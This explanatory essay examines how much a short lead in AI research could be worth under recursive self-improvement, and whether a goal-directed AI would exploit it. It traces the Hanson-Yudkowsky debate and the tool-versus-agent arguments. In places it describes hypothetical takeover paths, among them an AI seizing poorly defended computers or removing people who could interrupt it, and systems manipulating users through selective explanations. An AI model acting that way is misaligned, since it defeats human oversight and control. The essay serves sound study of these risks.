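# How much a short lead in AI development could be worth, and whether a goal-directed AI would use it

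## What a head start in AI research would mean

AI research and development involves writing the code for AI systems, gathering training data, running experiments and deciding which idea to try next. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s that this process could reinforce itself, because better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. If so, a developer with a short lead might end up with far more capable systems than its rivals. In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer one day ahead of its nearest rival would be decades ahead in what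 its systems could do.

That claim raises two questions: how much a lead is worth, and whether the leading system would remain an instrument of the people who built it or use the lead for its own goals. An answer to one doesn't settle the other, though people often answer both at once. A system could get decades ahead and still only answer its owners' questions, in which case the owners would hold the advantage. Or a system could have its own goals while progress stayed slow. It would then have rivals about as strong as itself.

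### Two ways to count a lead

The *calendar lead* is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same capability, in ordinary time. If a rival matches in March what the leader could do in January, the calendar lead is two months. The *progress lead* is the same gap measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, when human researchers did the work. The *speed-up factor* connects the two leads. It is how many times faster AI progress runs than at that earlier pace. At a factor of ten, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

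Write P(t) for the leader's progress at time t, counted in years at the old pace, and let the rival travel the same path a time L behind. The rival then stands at P(t − L), and the progress lead is

P(t) − P(t − L) = L × (average speed over the last L)

where speed means the slope of P, which in these units is just the speed-up factor. Nothing here is special to AI. Think of two cars on one road, an hour apart. While both drive at 50 km/h, they are 50 km apart. When the front car reaches the motorway and settles at 100 km/h, the distance stretches over the next hour to 100 km, though the second car still passes every signpost exactly one hour after the first.

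The gap in progress grows at a rate equal to the leader's speed now minus its speed a time L ago. So when progress accelerates, a constant calendar lead becomes a growing progress lead, even if the rival makes no mistakes. The gap shrinks if progress slows, and it closes if progress hits a ceiling, because the rival reaches the same ceiling a time L later.

For one day to equal ten years, the factor has to be about 3,650, the number of days in ten years. For one day to equal "decades", it has to be at least 7,300. At a factor of 2, one day is worth two days.

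| Speed-up factor | Lead of one day | Lead of one month | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days | 2 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 10 days | 10 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 100 days | about 8 years | 50 years |
| 3,650 | 10 years | about 300 years | about 1,800 years |

These figures assume that the speedup factor held for the whole lead, which matters more for long leads than for short ones. If progress jumped to ten times the old pace only a month ago, a six-month lead contains five months at the old pace and one at the new, so it is worth fifteen months of progress at the old pace. It would be worth five years only if the leader had kept up the new pace for all six months.

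The arithmetic is simple, and the dispute is over the size of the factor. Even a very large factor would not be enough to show that a short lead would result in an AI system dominating the world for its own ends. A full argument has to establish four things: progress becomes fast enough, the rival does not catch up by copying, the lead in progress gives real power, and the system acts on goals of its own.

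### How large the factor could be

The usual reason for expecting a large factor is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement. A small example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program described in Fortune (2025) that reviews the logs of its own performance on a coding test and changes its own code to score better. The term doesn't imply any particular speed. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fade. An *intelligence explosion* is the strong case, in which the loop produces years of progress in months or less.

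*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or weeks and gradual if it takes years. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff in which capabilities double every month, then every week, then every day.

Researchers measure takeoff in different ways, however. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, contrast the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who looks at the economy. On Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario about the next few years of AI, starts from a "superhuman coder", a system that does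 any coding task the best company engineer does, only faster and more cheaply. If the rapid gains happen inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the results, takeoff could be fast in clock time while the economy looks much as before.

In several of the best-known arguments for very fast progress, the speedup is a factor of ten or somewhat more. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts current algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that better methods make the same computing power go about three times as far each year. He thinks automated researchers could raise this to five orders of magnitude or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if research kept yielding progress at the rate some past data suggest and no other bottleneck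 appeared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in under ten years, a factor above ten, though for technology in general and not for AI alone.

If AI research ran ten times faster, a developer with a one-year lead would be a decade ahead at the old pace, but a one-day lead would be worth only ten days. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, and ten years at the old pace comes to five of them, or a hundred-thousandfold gain. For a one-day lead to be worth decades, AI would have to improve by at least that much every day.

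Some published factors are much larger. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, quotes the writer Sam Harris as saying that six months ahead of the competition is 500,000 years ahead "at a minimum", which is a factor of a million. Harris bases this on the speed of electronic circuits compared with biochemical ones, so the figure measures thinking time. A million times as much thinking may not yield a million times as much progress, since research also has to wait for experiments.

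One can also reach 3,650 by letting the factor grow without limit. Ord retells a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computer speeds have been doubling at a steady rate, say every two years, when AI systems take over the work that produces the doublings. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed. If each doubling counts as two years of progress at the old pace, and one smooths out the steps, the lead formula gives the value of a one-day lead. It is worth about five weeks thirty days before the end and two years one day before the end, and it reaches ten years only in the last three quarters of an hour.

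Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow such a curve all the way up. He objects that a curve can shoot up to infinity only if the *generation time*, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, falls towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks highly unlikely. Generation times are currently nowhere near zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. In the extreme case, with 90 days between models and no improvement in between, progress would come in steps, and a rival one day behind would be level with the leader on 89 days out of every 90 and a whole generation behind on the remaining day.

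The loop may not sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a collection of tasks that AI gradually takes over, with computing power and human labour held fixed. Tadepalli fitted the model to recent data and ran it many times with different plausible inputs. Progress reached self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the runs. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input: how quickly AI systems come to need less computing power for work they can already do. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion needs, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

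Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects bottlenecks to persist, so that a decade or more might pass between fully automated research and superintelligence. On that view, a one-day lead is worth very little. People who expect a gradual takeoff can still accept that AI could eventually speed up research by a large factor. They expect the speed-up to be slight at first, then modest, then dramatic, with time to see each stage.

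### Copying and power

The lead formula assumes that the rival stays a time L behind. Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI research, questioned this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for GPT-7 or GPT-8. Commenters pointed out that a company could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones. That only helps if the models stay inside the company, and one commenter thought someone would probably steal the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

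Copying directly shortens L, the rival's delay. If progress is ten times as fast, a rival that cuts its delay from six months to one cuts the progress lead from five years to ten months. Faster progress also increases the incentive to steal, because a thief who takes the leader's current model gains the whole progress lead at once. But copying takes time, and fast progress leaves little of it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on gradual takeoff, uses this to explain why no country came to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution. Rivals had decades to benefit from spies and leaks, and an entire economy to steal from. With an AI project, they would have less time and less to steal from.

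The "DSA" in that title stands for *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. A state would have one if it could disable every rival's weapons by computer attack before any of them could respond. The essay estimates that a calendar lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough even in a gradual takeoff, if the leader keeps it for a few years, and notes that technological leads of that length are reasonably common. Chan and colleagues likewise think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example.

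But a progress lead in AI is a lead in software, and much of what makes a state powerful is not software. Chan and colleagues point out that even a superhuman system would have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and whatever regulation applies. A laboratory that is ahead by ten years of progress but only one month of calendar time therefore has about a month to turn its designs into something that works before its rival has the same designs. A month may be plenty in computer security, but it probably isn't enough for anything that needs a new factory.

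### Tools, agents and goals

So far, "the leader" could be a company or a government with a very capable AI. In the last step of the argument, the leader is the AI itself, and whether that is right depends on what kind of system it is.

A *tool AI* answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of action to people, as a route planner does when it lists three routes for the driver to pick from. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions itself, as a coding system does when it receives a bug report, edits the files, runs the tests and submits the repair. A system is *goal-directed* if the best explanation of its actions is that it chose them because they bring about some outcome. A chess program is goal-directed because, however the opponent blocks an attack, its next moves still tend towards checkmate.

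An agent need not be goal-directed in any interesting sense. A program that pays the same bill every month acts without anyone's approval, but it keeps sending money to the old account if the supplier changes banks. A goal-directed system also need not have goals of its own. A chess program, for example, pursues what its builders wanted. To use a research lead for itself, a system would have to act in the world at large to pursue an outcome its builders did not intend.

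Very fast progress would probably mean using agents rather than tools, because human checks would slow it down. If research ran 3,650 times faster, a person who spent one working day checking a result would hold up several years of progress at the old pace. A developer who insists on human approval for each step therefore accepts much slower progress, and a developer in a race has a reason to drop that requirement. Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. However, the use of agents doesn't imply that they would have goals their builders don't share.

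## 1965–2008: Runaway self-improvement and the first dispute over one project pulling ahead

The argument that machines could keep improving themselves is older than any estimate of how fast they would do it. It comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

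1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is plausible too, since people built the first such machine and a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step 4 needs more support, because Good doesn't say how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

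The premises also don't include a rate of improvement. One generation of machines might take a week to design the next, or thirty years. If it takes thirty years, a rival one day behind would get each new machine one day late, and hardly anyone would notice. So we can't yet conclude anything about leads from the argument.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this passage three decades later and thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

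### Putting a clock on the explosion

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied a rate. The toy model that Ord retells is a simplified relative of his equations, which have two moving parts. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

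dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, the community spends R a year on artificial researchers and gets more of them per dollar as computers get cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would eventually cost 100 million dollars. If the world then spent 10 million dollars a year, making R one tenth, the community would become infinitely large in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much would shorten this to about four and a half years.

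He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that these depend on computers getting exponentially cheaper through technologies nobody had yet discovered. But he thought a hundredfold larger community was very likely, and compared its effect to getting relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in one year.

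In this model, c is also the speed-up factor for hardware, so at c = 100 a one-day lead is worth about three months. According to the equations, c reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinity point and 3,650 just over a day before it. The equations are least reliable near that point.

The model also leaves no room for anyone to have a lead. The variable x is a price, and anyone with a dollar gets the same computing power for it, so runaway improvement benefits every buyer at once. Solomonoff came closer to the question of leads in an afterthought, where he suspected that one large machine would be far more productive than the same hardware split among separate researchers, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to talk to each other. If he was right, a project that pooled its computers would outperform several smaller projects with the same total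 computing power.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such entity appeared, and mentioned a novelist who imagined the major changes taking hours. He based his argument on the steady improvement of computer hardware and an analogy with evolution, rather than an equation. People, he wrote, solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads first.

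Vinge saw limits to what speed alone could achieve. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at a single human insight. He also didn't assume that one project would reach superhuman intelligence first. Two of his four routes to it were large computer networks together with their users, and closer links between people and computers. If a network and its users became superhumanly intelligent together, it's hard to see who would be ahead.

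### A series that sums to four years

The shortest version of the runaway is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In November 1996 he put it to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, in a few lines that survive in a reply by the economist Robin Hanson (1996). Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. His essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which survives in a version from 2001, opens with the same thought. The result is the shrinking series of the toy model that Ord retells:

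2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and a day and a half remains before the speed becomes infinite.

The series depends on every doubling taking the same two subjective years of work. If each doubling instead takes q times as much work as the one before it, each interval is q/2 times the previous one, because the researchers have also become twice as fast.

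| Work per doubling, relative to the one before (q) | Successive intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years, 18 months, 13½ months | infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | steady doubling, no runaway |
| 3 | 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years | doublings get slower and slower |

Later researchers have tried to estimate quantities like q from data. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay arguing against sudden jumps, claims that designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last, which means q = 2. The automated researchers would then work ever faster, but computing power would still double every two years, so a one-day lead would stay worth one day.

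In 1996 Hanson objected that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. Another subscriber replied to the first objection the same day, arguing that extra speed alone is enough if computers already match human intelligence. That seems fair, but it doesn't address the second objection, which is the one about q. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied even Yudkowsky's starting point, saying that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that progress in computing came in jumps with waits in between.

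By 2008 Yudkowsky himself thought his old question naive, and the argument he then made no longer rested on a trend in chips.

### Crossing a threshold first

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a rapid rise in capability that begins in one small system and outpaces everything else.

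Yudkowsky argued that history shows only what happens when the process making the improvements stays nearly fixed. Natural selection has produced cats and butterflies, but its products have hardly changed how selection works, apart from a few exceptions such as sexual reproduction. Human brains have produced science, but nobody has yet rewritten the brain. A program able to redesign itself down to the machine code would have no fixed part, so its growth need not resemble any earlier curve. He expected such a program to make no progress if it was too weak to understand its own design, but to improve rapidly once it passed some threshold.

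A summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the strong form of this claim, that a self-improving process should either fizzle out or explode and is very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. In the table, steady doubling occurs only in the row where q is exactly 2. But *The Curve of Capability* claims that chip design has been in that row all along, so steady doubling can't be dismissed just because it requires one exact value of q.

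His main evidence was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. He argued that natural selection acted on the human line with roughly constant force and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step. He admitted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) that this was a sample of one and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

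In the same post, he compares runaway self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and k is the average number of those neutrons that split another atom. At k = 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total and the chain dies out. At k = 1.0006, it keeps growing. Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross the line between layers 56 and 57, and it did, so adding one layer turned a reaction that would die out into one that would keep growing. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, which multiplied the intensity by about 16,000.

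So if two AI projects with nearly the same design were a day apart, one might be growing explosively while the other was not growing at all. The size of a one-day lead still depends on the doubling time. It is a factor of nearly 17 million (24 doublings) if capability doubles every hour, but only 0.2% if it doubles every year. Knowing that k is just above 1 isn't enough to work out the doubling time, which also depends on how long each round takes. For AI, that is the generation time Ord worries about.

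Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a reactor repeats one identical step, whereas an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. A reader of the post doubted that the story showed anything Hanson would dispute. In this reader's view, Hanson was the one claiming to be in Fermi's position, with an established body of theory that made a definite prediction, while Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that a surprise might upset his calculations without saying where they went wrong. Another reader replied that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical model either.

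Crossing a threshold first gives a project a lead only if others can't quickly follow. Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody becomes dominant even if the participants share nothing. On a steeper one, a leader that keeps its discoveries private pulls ahead as its gains compound, but sharing prevents this. On a landscape with cliffs, even if the participants trade everything they know up to some date, the next discovery still gives one of them the option of taking over the world. He placed nanotechnology in the steep category and AI in the one with cliffs. He also expected an AI whose goals conflicted with human ones to take that option, since it would gain far more by seizing everything than by trading.

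### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began his reply with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve its other tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen what was coming years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

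Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed for lack of a few ideas. He thought even a trip forward in time to see modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also take thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools increased his team's own abilities far less than better brains had increased our ancestors' abilities during human evolution. We can't tell from one failed project which explanation is right, but it does show that seeing the right direction early and working on tools for making tools is not enough.

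Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. The margin is wide if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is narrow if information leaks, if competitors share standards that let them use what leaks, or if they buy from one another, because the winner then shares its gains with its suppliers. The first form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. For instance, an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs, which no one can do with an idea.

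They also disagreed about how much AI would depend on stored knowledge. Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program whose tasks included improving its own methods, and concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He then worked on Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. If knowledge is the bottleneck, progress comes in many pieces that projects can share, and a clever new design gives nobody a sudden advantage. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless because he saw it as a store of English labels with almost no understanding behind them. But rejecting Cyc doesn't refute the theory, since a better system might still need more knowledge than any single team could produce.

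### One project or many

Hanson conceded that a system's design could affect how fast it improves, and that if Yudkowsky's premises held, it would be reasonable to try to be first with a safe AI. He might even join the effort. He also conceded that a group with the last breakthrough in simulating human brains could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap by then. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could go from well below human level to well above it in less than a week. He wrote that such growth was far out of proportion to earlier growth rates and to the views of most AI researchers he had talked to. He traced the key issues to this timescale, which was much shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time others need to react.

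Neither man persuaded the other. They debated again in person in June 2011, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the debate lists a further post by Hanson from 2014 and one by Yudkowsky from 2017. An Econlib post on the book supported Hanson's side and predicted that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moved first.

Hanson also thought growth could become much faster, so this was not a dispute between fast and slow. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to a later essay of his, quotes him as expecting that the world economy, which now doubles every fifteen years, may one day double every few months or faster. The figure under discussion in 2008 was a doubling time of one month. That is a speed-up factor of 180, so by the lead formula a rival one month behind in everything would be fifteen years behind at the old pace.

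In Hanson's world, however, a rival is a month behind in only some things. Suppose the leading project makes only 1% of the progress it relies on, and both it and its rival get the other 99% at the same time from suppliers, publications and leaks. Only the 1% counts towards the gap, which shrinks from fifteen years to about eight weeks, even though growth is just as explosive as before.

A project can come to dominate without any explosion if its gains stay private. Suppose two projects start level, one improves by 30% a year and the other by 20%, and neither can copy the other. The first is five times as capable after twenty years and about 25 times as capable after forty. But even a very fast explosion gives no one a large lead if the gains spread as they appear. For a single day's lead to be worth decades, the leader would need both enormous speed and nearly complete privacy, and Hanson's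 examples mostly concern privacy.

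## 2012–2019: Whether an advanced AI could remain a tool

In the scenario Yudkowsky defended in 2008, the system that pulls ahead acts for itself. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that it had to. People kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the institute, partly because he thought it had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

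His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including A, its likely effects and other actions that scored well. An agent carries out A.

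If programmers can separate the steps, they can choose either ending. Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in nearly all modern software, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because neither step is an instruction to make P as large as possible in the world.

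He also thought a tool could take part in recursive self-improvement. A developer could run it through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. If that works, a laboratory could gain years of progress and still have a system that only displays answers. If the system needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and a person could decide whether to collect it.

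Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to beat other teams. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against such people. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a very powerful agent's goals, he would still have put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory first.

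### What it takes to rank plans

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had already considered an AI that only answers questions. He argued that it would need goals just to decide how to think, since it would have to choose what to learn, which ideas to pursue and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague, because ordinary software also searches for good answers without trying to do anything else. Yudkowsky therefore discussed how planning programs work in his reply later in 2012.

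In Karnofsky's first step, the planner has to find good plans without looking at most of the possible ones. With ten options at each of twenty decisions, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. For hard problems, finding a good plan takes invention. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write new programs. So most of what makes an advanced AI powerful is already in the first step, which the tool and the agent share.

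That doesn't show that the search would affect anything outside the computer. A chess program searches far better than any person and still only picks chess moves. Yudkowsky's second argument, about the explanation step, is more damaging. The full explanation for a chess program's recommended move is a tree of billions of positions, so the program has to select what to show, and it needs some standard for a good explanation. If the standard is that the user approves of the plan, persuasive explanations score well whether or not the plan is good. If the standard is that the user's beliefs turn out to be accurate, a forecast that a bank will fail could score well because it makes depositors withdraw their money. In both cases, choosing what to display is a way of acting through the user.

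Karnofsky's tool avoids this if its summaries follow fixed rules, as a map does. But drivers can read a map because they already know what a road is. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on his proposal, points out that an advanced plan might consist of implementing a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Nobody could tell from such a list whether the plan was good, so the user would depend on the system's summary of what the plan would lead to.

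Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He conceded that a planner that only answers questions might turn out to be the best design, but argued that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

### Four types of system

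Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided advanced systems into four types. They differ in how much they leave to people.

| Type | What it does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Computes, without a design aimed at pursuing goals | What to compute and what to do with the result |
| Oracle | Answers questions | Which questions to ask and whether to act on the answers |
| Genie | Carries out a broad command, then waits | Each new command |
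| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards distant objectives | Its objectives, before it starts |

The types overlap, since an oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering. The types also combine how far a system pursues goals with how much say people have while it runs. Katja Grace (2014) separates the two in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to this part of the book. For example, a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books might have neither goals nor supervision.

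Bostrom suggested that people could supervise a genie or a sovereign by having it describe what it was about to do before doing it. Grace doubts that this would help much if the system is wrong about what people value and doesn't know it. The future is too complicated to describe in full, and the system would have no reason to mention a detail its owner would object to.

According to Bostrom, each type could more or less do the work of the others. For example, someone could turn an oracle into a slow genie by asking it which signals to send to a robot and forwarding every answer. A developer therefore doesn't give up much power by building an oracle. Bostrom warned that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. In that case the AI would remain a tool, and the danger would come from the operator.

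Bostrom also doubted that a tool would stay as passive as it looked. Software running a sophisticated search has to plan the search, including where to look first and how to use its computing power. That plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, explains why such a plan might come up. If a tool needed searches that powerful, Bostrom thought it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see its goals.

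The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan could be to let it act.

Both cases require more than the calculation itself. In Bostrom's case, the software must already control something outside itself, such as an account that can rent servers. In the other, a person has to agree to the plan. A route planner meets neither condition. But an AI research system usually needs to start programs and use large amounts of computing power, so it's much harder to isolate than a route planner.

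### Gwern's case for agents

Even if a tool can be safe, people may not keep using it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. The first is economic. People are slow, and they become the bottleneck as everything around them speeds up. If a person's decisions account for half the time a trading system takes to place an order, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. If people take up a fraction h of the original time, the whole process can never run more than 1/h times as fast.

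"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, is an example of how people can end up doing less as software improves. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing the opening moves.

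Chess suits Gwern's argument because the result is clear and a lost game does little harm. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents elsewhere. Some answers are also hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof might take years to discover, but if it is written in a formal language, a simple program can verify it quickly, so requiring approval adds little delay. The economic argument also only implies that people will build agents, and agents needn't have broad aims.

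Gwern's second reason is that systems which make choices also learn better. Suppose a system has to find which of 1,000 temperature settings is the lowest that melts a new alloy. It may need on the order of a thousand tests if someone else picks them at random, but only ten if it picks each one itself, always halfway between the highest setting that left the alloy solid and the lowest that melted it.

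Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples to use or how to design the next network. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, reached positions that never came up in the human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

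Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He grants that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can make them much more expensive to train.

This argument counts too much as an action. A network that chooses which corner of a photograph to examine changes nothing outside its own computation. Karnofsky's tool could make any number of such choices and still end by displaying an answer. Even AlphaGo's games against itself took place on a simulated board. The argument supports acting in the world only where learning requires experiments there. AI research does need experiments, but most run on the developer's own computers, so a system could choose them freely without access to anything else.

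Language models are partial evidence against Gwern's view. They acquired broad abilities by predicting text that people had chosen for them, which is close to how he describes a tool. But as he notes in a later revision, GPT-3 learned this way and could still imitate agents surprisingly well. To turn such a model into an agent, a developer can write a short program that gives it a task, carries out the command it produces, shows it the result and repeats. Karnofsky was right that the difference between a tool and an agent can lie in the last step, but this also makes it easy for anyone with access to the model to turn one into the other.

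### Research without a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI could automate AI research but denied that this required one unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One might propose network designs while others write the code, run the tests and compare the results. The better designs then improve the services, which do the next round of work better. The collection improves itself, though no single service has to rewrite itself or pursue a goal beyond its task.

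In principle, this would allow fast progress with no independent actor. The lead formula depends on the speed of progress, not on whether one system or five hundred produce it. The advantage would belong to the managers of the leading company.

This is harder to imagine at very high speeds, because someone has to assign the tasks and decide which results matter. If progress were ten times faster, managers who met once a week would see ten weeks of progress at the old pace between meetings. If it were 3,650 times faster, they would see 70 years. Software would have to assign most of the work, and that software would be an agent. Its authority could still be limited, for example to one project and a fixed budget, but at that speed nobody could check each decision to make sure it stayed within those limits.

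Bostrom had already questioned whether specialised services would be enough, because the tasks in a modern economy are too varied and change too often for anybody to write special software for all of them. He thought software that learns new tasks for itself would have a great advantage. Drexler answered that developing new services could itself be a service. The evidence from language models has since supported Bostrom on generality, because a single model now does many jobs that once needed separate programs. But a general system can still do a bounded job, such as translating one page, even if it can also run a project for a week.

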